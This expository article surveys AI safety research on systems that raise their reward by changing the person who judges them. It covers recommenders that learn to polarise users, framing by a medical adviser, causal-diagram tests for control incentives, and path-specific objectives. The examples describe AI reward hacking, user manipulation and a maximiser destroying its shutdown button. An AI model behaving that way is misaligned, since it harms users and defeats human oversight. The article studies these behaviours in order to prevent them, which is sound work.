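# Removing an AI system's incentive to change the person who judges it

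## An assistant scored by a person it can change

Many AI systems learn from the reactions of the people who use them. A recommender system, which picks the next post or video on a media platform, is typically rewarded when the user clicks. Chatbots learn from the ratings people give their answers. In both cases, a person's reaction is a proxy for the quality of the work. The judge is the person whose approval, clicks, choices or stated preferences determine the system's reward.

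An assistant can raise its score by doing good work or by changing the judge. A reader whose tastes have narrowed is easier to please than one with wide interests, and a patient steered towards the treatment that patients tend to rate highly will probably rate it highly too. A system trained to maximize reward has no built-in reason to stick to good work when changing the judge would raise its score more. Several proposals from AI safety research try to fix this by altering what counts towards the score, so that changing the judge no longer raises it.

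### Reward and the person who supplies it

The usual setting for these proposals is reinforcement learning. At each step, a program called the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a choice of action, or into probabilities over several actions. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy over many trials towards the one with the highest expected total reward.

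Nothing in that procedure refers to what the designers intended. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the job into building an agent that is good at optimising reward and building a process that gives it suitable rewards. The paper warns that the agent may be able to interfere with the reward process, and gives social media as an example of where this may already happen. If a recommender is meant to serve useful content but collects more "likes" by manipulating its users' emotions, it has weakened the link between the reward and the task.

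When the reward comes from a person, some interference of this kind is hard to avoid, because the judge has to read the post or hear the advice before reacting to it, and doing so changes them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to systems that learn what a person wants while acting on it. The system can then optimise the person's feedback as well.

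Designers can easily overlook the person because the system's records contain only behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but an article about federal politics will probably do better with Alice. Predicting the next click therefore also requires knowing the user's actual interests, which the system never observes even though its recommendations affect them.

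In this literature, a system has an incentive to change a person if policies that change the person earn more reward. The system need not want or plan to change anyone. Even a simple learning rule that has no representation of people can end up with a policy that changes them.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers draw causal graphs to show which changes in a person raise an assistant's score, and how. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. *Causality*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a garden sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and turns green 30% of the time when it is off. The graph has one arrow, from the sprinkler to the grass.

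An intervention sets a variable by force and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. In the garden example, observing that the grass is green should raise someone's estimate that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%, because the two are correlated. Painting the grass green should leave the estimate at 30%, because the sprinkler affects the grass but the grass doesn't affect the sprinkler.

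A counterfactual asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose that the sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and that grass turns green only from rain or from the sprinkler. One morning the sprinkler is running and the lawn is green, and we want to know whether the lawn would have been green if the sprinkler had stayed off. We can infer that it has not rained because the sprinkler is running. If we keep the weather the same but switch the sprinkler off, the grass is not green. To answer any counterfactual this way, we work out the background facts from what happened, change one thing, and run the mechanism again.

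The recommender can be drawn as a graph with three nodes, labelled "posts", "opinion" and "clicks". One arrow runs from posts straight to clicks, because people click on some posts more than on others whatever their views. A second arrow runs from posts to opinion, and a third from opinion to clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use this graph for a recommender whose designers want it to fit posts to the user's interests without using polarising content to make the user click more predictably. They mark posts as the agent's decision and clicks as its utility, the quantity it maximises, which makes the graph a causal influence diagram.

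The designers are happy for the system to earn clicks along the direct arrow, but not by changing the user's opinions. A more elaborate counterfactual separates the two routes. It is how often this user would click on the posts she was shown if she held the opinions that a different, apolitical set of posts would have left her with. Nobody can observe this, since no user reads one set of posts while holding the opinions produced by another, but one can calculate it with a good enough causal model.

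### Beliefs, wants and decisions

An AI system can change a person in at least three ways. It can change what the person believes, for instance by convincing them that a drug has few side effects. It can change what the person wants, as when months of recommendations turn a casual interest in politics into a desire for one side's commentary. It can also change a particular decision without much changing the person's beliefs or wants.

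*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that systems trained to do well over long stretches of interaction have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Evans and Kasirzadeh put opinions, preferences and interests into a single variable. Combining them may do little harm for a recommender, but the distinction matters more for an adviser, whose job is to change beliefs by telling people true things, and whose clients would object to having their preferences changed. A rule against all influence would forbid that job, while a rule that protects only preferences would still let the adviser steer clients' decisions by changing their beliefs.

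### A medical adviser

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a program advises patients who must choose between an operation and a drug. It can describe the operation's risk by the share of patients who survive or the share who die. Both descriptions are true, and each can be worked out from the other. Presenting the same options with different wording, order or emphasis is called framing. With the survival wording, 80% of patients choose the operation, and with the death wording, 55% do. The patients later report how satisfied they are, and the program's reward is that reported satisfaction. Those who had the operation report 1 on average and those who took the drug report 0.6, whichever wording they heard.

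| Wording | Choose the operation | Choose the drug | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rates | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.92 |
| Death rates | 55% | 45% | 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82 |

A program that maximises satisfaction will always use the survival wording. Its reward does not mention surgery, but if a fraction *p* of patients choose surgery, expected satisfaction is 0.6 + 0.4*p*, so any wording that moves patients towards surgery raises the score. If the two satisfaction figures were swapped, the same program would use the death wording, which would score 0.78 against 0.68 for the survival wording.

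The patients come out more satisfied, and the program may benefit some of them. But at least 25 in every 100 would have decided differently had they heard the other wording, and the program made that decision for them based on an average. It would have done the same if the extra 0.4 came from a more comfortable ward.

The invented percentages are close to real ones. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report from this work that 82% of respondents preferred surgery after reading that 90 of 100 surgical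 patients live through the post-operative period, compared with 56% of those who read that 10 of 100 die during surgery or soon after. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as clinic patients.

It is less clear what the wording changes in the reader's mind. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger gap, with 81.3% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20.0% under the mortality wording. The mortality version gives running totals (10 dead during treatment, 32 by one year, 66 by five years), and when students were asked to explain their answers, some had added these together and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato gave the deaths as separate numbers to be added, the framing effect disappeared. So in this well-known case, much of the effect may come from a false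 belief about how many people die, which clearer figures would correct. The invented adviser is a harder problem because its patients understand the figures and the wording still influences them.

### A learner that finds the strategy by itself

In the adviser example, a reader can work out the profitable wording by hand. Evans and Kasirzadeh used a simulation to test whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy without being given a description of how people change. The simulation was an early demonstration of what they call user tampering.

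Their recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click. Each user has three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other types, while the "centrist" starts with 40% for centrist posts and 20% for each of the others. Training draws one of five such users at random for each run.

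Evans and Kasirzadeh then added one rule about how users change. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, that user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum of 75%. The same holds in reverse for right-wing users. They based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they present it as a simplification. The recommender receives only the number of posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, not the rule or the probabilities.

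Some arithmetic shows what there is to find. Thirty left-wing posts shown to the strong left user yield 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that the recommender begins with ten right-wing posts. They yield about one click between them, but with the factor at its average of 1.055 each time they lift the user's left-wing click rate from 40% to about 68%. The remaining twenty posts, all left-wing, then bring in nearly 14 clicks, for a total of almost 15. Annoying the user first is worth it. (A real learner does a little worse than this, since it must first find out which way the user leans.)

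Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. They chose the basic form over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges on the optimal policy, so training could not end in a harmless strategy if another strategy yielded more reward. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times on each user.

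The recommender followed the same three phases with every user except the centrist. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it tried out centrist posts and posts from the user's own side, which revealed the user's leaning. For the next quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, despite their low click rate. For the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side and collected the clicks. The centrist serves as a control because the polarisation rule does not apply to that user. With the centrist, the recommender followed the user's initial tastes. The three phases also appeared with four new users whose profiles were not used in training.

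The polarising policy earned little more reward than a crude comparison policy that recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Evans and Kasirzadeh consider this a reason for more worry, because retraining kept producing the polarising policy even though gentler ones did about as well. A platform watching only its click totals would also have had trouble telling the polarising policy from the crude one.

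It is unclear how far the result carries over to real platforms. The experimenters built the recommender's influence over users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a learner will use such influence if it exists, but not how strong it is on real users. The first version of the paper concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from five simulated users and three sources. The later version recommends "significant caution" until safer designs are available.

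### Four designs

Four designs are meant to remove the system's incentive to change its judge by altering how the system is scored or how it learns from the judge. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes path-specific objectives, which count an action's effects along some causal routes and ignore those that run through a protected part of the world, such as the person's preferences. Current-preference evaluation scores future outcomes by the preferences the person has now, even if those preferences later change. Uninfluenceable learning, a term from Armstrong and colleagues, treats the person's preferences as a fact that the system can discover but not alter. Under decoupled approval, the person gives feedback on an action sampled independently of the one the system takes.

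## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues define incentives and give a way to check whether a new scoring rule has removed one. The check requires only a diagram of what influences what, so a designer can run it before measuring how strongly posts affect opinions. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) extends the definitions to groups of variables and compares them with formal accounts of intention.

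### The diagram and the model behind it

In a causal influence diagram, squares mark decisions and diamonds mark utilities. If there are several utilities, the agent maximises their expected sum. Every other variable is a structure node. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing, and all other arrows represent causal influence. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

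The diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal influence model adds this by giving each node except the decision a function that computes its value from the nodes pointing into it and a random term, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. The agent supplies the decision's function, which is its policy. With a policy in place, the model becomes an ordinary causal model, and one can work out interventions and counterfactuals as in the garden example. Many different models fit the same diagram. For example, polarising posts might make readers click more in one model and less in another.

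In the full recommendation diagram, the posts are still the decision and clicks the utility, but opinion has two nodes because the posts change it. "Original opinions" are the ones the user arrives with, and no arrow runs from the posts to them. "Influenced opinions" are the ones the user holds after seeing the posts, and arrows run to them from both the original opinions and the posts. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues also include the system's own model of the user's opinions, which it consults before choosing posts.

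### The definition, with numbers

Suppose a recommender can show a moderate reader either balanced posts, which leave the reader moderate, or polarising posts, which make the reader partisan. The expected number of clicks per hundred posts depends on both the posts and the reader's resulting opinions, as in this invented table.

| Posts | Clicks from a moderate reader | Clicks from a partisan reader |
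|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 30 |
| Polarising | 40 | 70 |

Only two of these four numbers can occur in practice, because the posts affect the reader's opinions. Balanced posts leave the reader moderate and earn 50 clicks, while polarising posts leave the reader polarised and earn 70, so the optimal policy is to polarise. The recommender will never observe the 40 clicks that polarising posts would earn if the reader still had the opinions that balanced posts would have left, but we need that number to find out how much of the policy's score depends on the change in opinion.

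The definition of an instrumental control incentive makes this comparison for any variable *X*:

$$E[\,U_{X_d} \mid c\,] \neq E[\,U \mid c\,]$$

Here *U* is the agent's utility, *c* is what the agent has observed before choosing, and *d* is some alternative decision. $X_d$ is the value that *X* would have taken if the agent had chosen *d*. $U_{X_d}$ is a nested counterfactual, the utility the agent would get if it acted as it actually does but *X* took the value $X_d$. In both expectations the agent follows an optimal policy, and the inequality must hold for every optimal policy.

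The formula means that, given what the agent has observed, its expected utility would change if only this variable behaved as though the agent had chosen *d*. For the reader's opinion, the left side is 40 and the right side is 70, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

The same calculation applies to the medical adviser, which always uses the survival wording. The wording affects satisfaction only through the patient's decision, so if patients decided as they would have after hearing the death wording, the score would fall from 0.92 to 0.82. The adviser therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the patient's decision.

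The inequality can hold in either direction, so the definition is a little broader than its name suggests. Suppose polarising posts also tire readers, and tired readers click less, but the posts are catchy enough to get more clicks than balanced posts anyway. Expected clicks would be higher if the reader were as fresh as balanced posts would have left them. Under the definition, this is an incentive on tiredness, even though tiring the reader reduces the recommender's clicks. The definition covers every variable through which the agent's choice affects its score, including those through which the choice lowers it.

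### Reading the incentive off the graph

We can see from the diagram, without the table of clicks, that opinion is at risk. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. A diagram admits the incentive if at least one model that fits the diagram has it.

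One half of the proof shows that the criterion is sound, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no incentive. Without the path, either the decision has no route to the variable or the variable has no route to the utility. If the decision cannot reach the variable, the variable takes the same value whichever action the agent picks, so replacing it with its value under *d* changes nothing. If the variable cannot reach the utility, replacing its value may change the variable but not the score. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal. The argument does not depend on the strength or form of any influence, so it holds in every model that fits the diagram.

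The other half shows that the criterion is complete, which means that no rule based on the graph alone could exclude more cases. For any diagram with a path, one can build a model that has the incentive. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the optimal choice is 1 and gives a utility of 1. If the variable in the middle instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the later variables copy that 0 and the utility is 0.

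In the recommendation diagram, influenced opinions and clicks lie on such a path. The original opinions do not, because the posts come later and cannot change them. The incentive to influence clicks is harmless in itself, and without it a recommender would have no reason to find posts people like. The graph does not show which influence is welcome, so the designers have to decide which incentives they object to.

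A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, so finding one is weaker evidence than finding none. Suppose the medical adviser's patients were equally satisfied with surgery and with the drug, at 0.8. The diagram would be the same, because the wording would still change their decisions and their decisions would still lead to a satisfaction score. But every wording would score 0.8, so the incentive would be gone. Carey points out that nobody has yet established how often a real incentive exists when the diagram admits one. He suggests that a proof might be modelled on an existing result, that variables connected in a causal graph are statistically dependent in almost all models. Even such a proof would not show how large the incentive is, since a path through opinion looks the same whether polarising readers gains the system one extra click or a thousand.

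### Control that the agent lacks

Value of control, an older concept from decision analysis, is how much an agent's best expected utility would rise if it could set a variable directly. Carey illustrates it with a game in which a player scores 1 for correctly guessing how a hidden fair coin has landed. The player's expected score is 0.5, but it would be 1 if the player could place the coin heads up, so the value of control is 0.5. But the player cannot influence the coin, and so has no instrumental control incentive on it.

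In the recommendation diagram, every node other than the decision admits positive value of control, including users' original opinions. A recommender might well do better if it could choose what its users believed before they arrived, but that is no reason to worry about a system that can't choose this.

There can also be an instrumental control incentive when the value of control is zero. In the table of clicks, the recommender already gets 70, the highest number available, by making the reader partisan. Direct control of the reader's opinion would add nothing, so its value of control is zero. But the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the 70 depends on how the posts changed the reader. A designer who checked only for value of control would miss this incentive when the system already had complete control over the reader's opinion.

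### Incentive and intention

An instrumental control incentive describes what affects an optimal agent's score. People who complain of manipulation usually also mean that the influence was the reason for the action. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention in AI. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) quotes a standard textbook on multiagent systems that calls trying to define intention "the road to hell".

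Some researchers use the same causal models to define intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask whether another policy would have done at least as well if the variable had been guaranteed to turn out as it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this test to apply to particular outcomes. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good.

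Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will. (Whether foreseeing the damage makes him any less to blame is a separate, moral question.)

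Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Someone might give to charity to help others, impress friends and save tax, but would keep the money if only one of these applied. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be intended together, as long as the set contains nothing unnecessary. If the donor also receives the charity's newsletter but would have given without it, the newsletter is not part of the set.

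Ward and colleagues differ from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner over outcomes that the agent gets by luck. Suppose that a video recommender uses addictive content to maximise viewing time, and that its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which scores even better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition says that an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it is the best one possible under the policy, which implies that the recommender intends a sleeping user to watch but not one who is awake. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the recommender intends only the viewing that its choice of content causes. They prove that, in an agent's own model of the world, its decision is always a cause of whatever it intends.

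One difference between intent and an instrumental control incentive is that intent depends on the agent's own model, while the incentive is computed in a model of the real environment. The graphical criterion is the same for both. An agent can intend to influence a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through the variable to its utility.

A particular model can still have the incentive without the intention, as in the table of clicks. If the reader were certain to become partisan anyway, balanced posts would get 30 clicks and polarising posts 70, because a partisan reader is useful to the recommender only if it also has polarising posts to show. Balanced posts would still be worse than polarising ones despite the guarantee, so the recommender does not intend to influence the reader's opinion under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test.

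Carey proposes a second test that works in reverse. Under this test, the influence is intentional if the optimal policy would do no better than the alternative once its effect on the variable is removed. Polarising posts would earn only 40 clicks from a reader who stayed moderate, fewer than the 50 from balanced posts, so the influence counts as intentional. This seems closer to what most people would say about a recommender that radicalises its readers and then feeds them what they have come to like. It also suggests caution about clearing a system of manipulation based on any single definition of intent.

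### Testing language models for intention

Researchers can't easily inspect what a trained system believes about the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Under this version, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with the belief-based version for a system that responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches policy only when the new policy is strictly better.

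The behavioural definition of intention is first applied to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and kept heading right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course for the coin, so by this definition they intended to get it.

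Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by stating in the prompt that some outcome was guaranteed. In one case, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 replied that the user should call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

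In another case, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, and if the user had suggested an apple, it kept steering towards bananas. When GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to the banana once the user had done so. On the behavioural definition, it intended the intermediate step as well as the goal.

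Another case gave a questionable result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because the behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the extra sentence named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and the extra sentence made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful.

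A sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may also tell the model something new or make a rule more salient. The heart-attack case has the same weakness, since the arrival of an ambulance could change what counts as good advice whatever the model was aiming at. The banana case is more convincing because the apple serves as a control. A similar sentence that did not deliver the goal left the strategy unchanged. But these are single illustrative conversations, and Ward and colleagues counted any change in a reply's meaning as a change of policy. The tests show how one might look for an intention to influence a user, but they are weak evidence about how often language models have one.

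### What the designer has to get right

The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers a single decision, but a recommender or chatbot makes many, and whether one decision carries an incentive can depend on the policy at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9-9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but an agent that has set it to 8 has none, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

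When an agent makes several decisions, we can either treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, or take one decision at a time and treat the rest as ordinary variables. Carey proves that the chosen decision carries no instrumental control incentive on a variable if the resulting diagram has no path from that decision through the variable to the utility. This holds whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. *MONA* (2025) applies the one-decision-at-a-time method to ordinary reinforcement learning and finds that each action carries an incentive to control every later state and reward. For a recommender, the later states include the user.

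The definition also assumes an optimal agent. A partly trained system may never learn that polarising readers raises its score, or may keep doing something that doesn't raise it. An optimal system can also change people as a side effect of raising its score in other ways, which Carey analyses separately as impact incentives.

The most serious limit is that the designer has to draw the right diagram. If a team wrongly assumes that its posts have no effect on opinions and leaves out that arrow, the criterion can rule out an incentive that the real system has. Adding an arrow that doesn't belong is less serious. It can only raise a false alarm, because it adds paths, and a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists.

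Two people who agree on all the physical facts can still draw different diagrams. Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, of a system trained with Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. One can draw the whole system as an agent that maximises reward. The next state then lies on a path from the action to the reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If one instead draws only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, the incentive disappears. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on a path from the action to the utility, although the program and its behaviour are the same.

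Carey suggests that a more basic account of which variables count as decisions might settle such cases, but expects the answer to still depend partly on the modeller's choices. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender was a Q-learner. If its diagram were drawn the second way, the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on its users' opinions, but it would still have polarised them.

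## Path-specific objectives: scoring an action as if it had left the person alone

When a diagram shows a path from the system's decision through the person to the score, the designers can redefine the score. The new score depends on the person as they would have been if the system had made a different decision.

### Ignoring one channel

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) gave an early formal version of this idea and credited it to the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah. The channel could be, for example, the source code that computes an AI system's reward. A system that ignores effects through that code gains nothing by rewriting it.

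Taylor's score uses two separate draws of the system's action. The first, *A*, determines the channel *B*. The second, *A′*, determines everything else about the outcome *C*:

$$v_d(d') = E[\,U(C)\,], \quad A \sim d,\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; A' \sim d',\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

Here *d* and *d′* are rules that give each action a probability, and *do* marks an intervention. The rule *d* is optimal if no other rule *d′* would score higher while the channel still behaves as it does under *d*.

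Taylor illustrates this with a system that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. Its utility depends on whether someone has pressed the button.

| Action | State of the button afterwards | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 0 | 9 |

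An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the system shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and given that, it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, the button gets pressed, and given that, it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions with equal probability. Each then scores 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

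So the system leaves the button alone, but its actual utility is always 0, because each of its two actions leads to the button state in which that action is worthless. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to the post, proposed setting the channel by a separate distribution of actions that the system does not optimise. Taylor objected that this distribution might have little to do with real life. If it consisted of random actions that never lead anyone to press the button, the system would be sure that the button was unpressed and would not look.

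A comment on Taylor's post describes another weakness. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the button gets pressed. The system sees the result, then makes either a paperclip, which is useful only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is useful only if it is not. It should choose the object that will be useful given the result. But the formula gives the button a 50% chance of being pressed whatever the coin shows, so the system always makes whichever object is worth more. Ignoring the coin has no benefit, because the system cannot influence it. A recommender with this flaw would disregard what a user had just told it about her tastes.

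### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea for reinforcement learning, where a system acts many times and the effects build up. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The robust state, *S*, contains things that designers can write a sensible reward for, such as the bandwidth a platform's recommendations use. The delicate state, *Z*, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

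They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to write. With political views, there may be no ranking that would be ethical to build into a machine. In other cases a ranking exists, but the designers can't be trusted to describe it. A penalty may also be hard to enforce. If the delicate state is the code that computes the reward, a system that has altered the code may no longer receive the penalty for altering it. The law can also forbid a reward that would be easy to write, since a trading system rewarded for moving the price of an asset may be committing market manipulation. Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges are asked to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

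It isn't enough to leave the delicate state out of the reward, as the recommender rewarded only for clicks shows.

Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, making people type a folder's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. The method is meant for states that can withstand accidental influence but not deliberate manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be like this, because most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions.

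### Building the score

To score an action, the designers first pick a default action *ā* to compare it with. They also assume a policy *π* for all later decisions, so that only the present decision varies. Suppose the default for the recommender with the invented table of clicks is to show balanced posts.

The next step is to work out what the delicate state would be under the default. Balanced posts leave the reader moderate. The designers then use that value wherever the delicate state affects anything else, and add up the reward each candidate action would earn. Polarising posts would get 40 clicks from a reader who was still moderate, and balanced posts would get 50. The 70 clicks that polarising posts get in practice no longer count, because they depend on the reader having become partisan. The recommender therefore shows balanced posts.

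In symbols, the path-specific objective for a candidate action *a* is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

up to a constant. *G′* is the diagram with the ignored routes removed, ε stands for the background facts, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under the default. The constant is the expected utility of the default action. Strictly, the objective is a difference from the default, which gives polarising posts −10 and balanced posts 0, but subtracting the same number from every action doesn't change which is best.

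Background facts are the same in the actual world and in the imagined world where the system took the default action, which resolves the coin example. If the coin has landed heads, it has landed heads in both worlds, so the system can act on what it sees. Likewise, a reader who came back from a political rally this morning did so in both.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) provides the underlying definition, showing how to measure an effect along some causal routes and not others. To switch off an arrow, Pearl computes the variable at its head as if the variable at its tail had the value it would have had under the reference action. In one example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects their recovery. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, it would have to give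 each patient the drug while holding their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. Prescribing the same dose of aspirin for everyone would answer a different question, because some people take aspirin anyway and the drug may work differently for them. For the same reason, the recommender's score uses the opinions each reader would have had under the reference action, rather than an approved set of opinions.

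The result depends heavily on the choice of default. If polarising posts were the default, the inserted reader would be partisan and polarising posts would win 70 to 30. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals, including the other three designs, can be read as different ways of filling in the delicate state.

### Why no incentive remains

To prove that the incentive is gone, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram in which the new score equals the ordinary one. They start with the full diagram of actions, robust states, delicate states and rewards at each step, then delete every arrow into a later delicate state from an action or a robust state. If they deleted only the arrows from actions, a recommender could still change a user's opinions indirectly, for instance by first changing which groups she belongs to.

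No directed path now leads from the present action to any later delicate state, so the action cannot affect reward through that state. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. A system trained on the new score behaves like an optimal agent in this cut-down diagram because, by Pearl's definition, the effect of an action along the remaining arrows equals its total effect in a model where the delicate state takes its default values. The policy that maximises the path-specific objective in the real diagram is therefore the one that maximises ordinary reward in the cut-down model.

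The proof requires the inserted value to be independent of the candidate action and everything that follows from it, but the value can be inaccurate. The arrows out of the delicate state stay in place, so the recommender can still learn that a reader likes cycling and show her cycling posts. It no longer gains anything from making her like cycling more, though its posts may still do so as a side effect.

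### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with a small example. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there too late, for a reward of only 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the water, which changes the delicate state, in this case the person's position.

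| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | No use |

An ordinary agent pushes the person off the short path and then takes it, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent scores every later step as if the person were still where they are now. Because that position is on the short path, the short path is never worth taking, so the agent takes the long one.

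To judge the outcomes, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a corrected reward, hidden from the agents, that subtracts 11 for barging. They tested one version of the path-specific agent that always takes the action it chooses and another that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then short path | 10 | – | −1 |
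| Path-specific | Long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The random version sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. At its next decision, the inserted value is the person's present position, which is now the river, so the short path is worth 10. The agent takes that path, as it would if the person had slipped. After an accident, the short path brings the corrected total to −1 and the long path brings it to −10, so the agent gains nothing by acting as if the person were still in the way.

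The low ordinary reward is intended, because that reward leaves out something that matters. The score removes the agent's motive to barge but does nothing else to protect the person. With these rewards, barging and then taking the long path would also total 1, because the score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. Even a small penalty for the wasted step would make taking the long path without barging strictly better, but the agent would then leave the person alone only to save time.

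### Leaving a person alone and keeping them the same

A more obvious remedy is to penalise the system whenever the person changes. In the ice-cream example, the penalty of 11 would work. Carroll and colleagues take this approach with recommender systems, and other researchers have used it to limit side effects in general.

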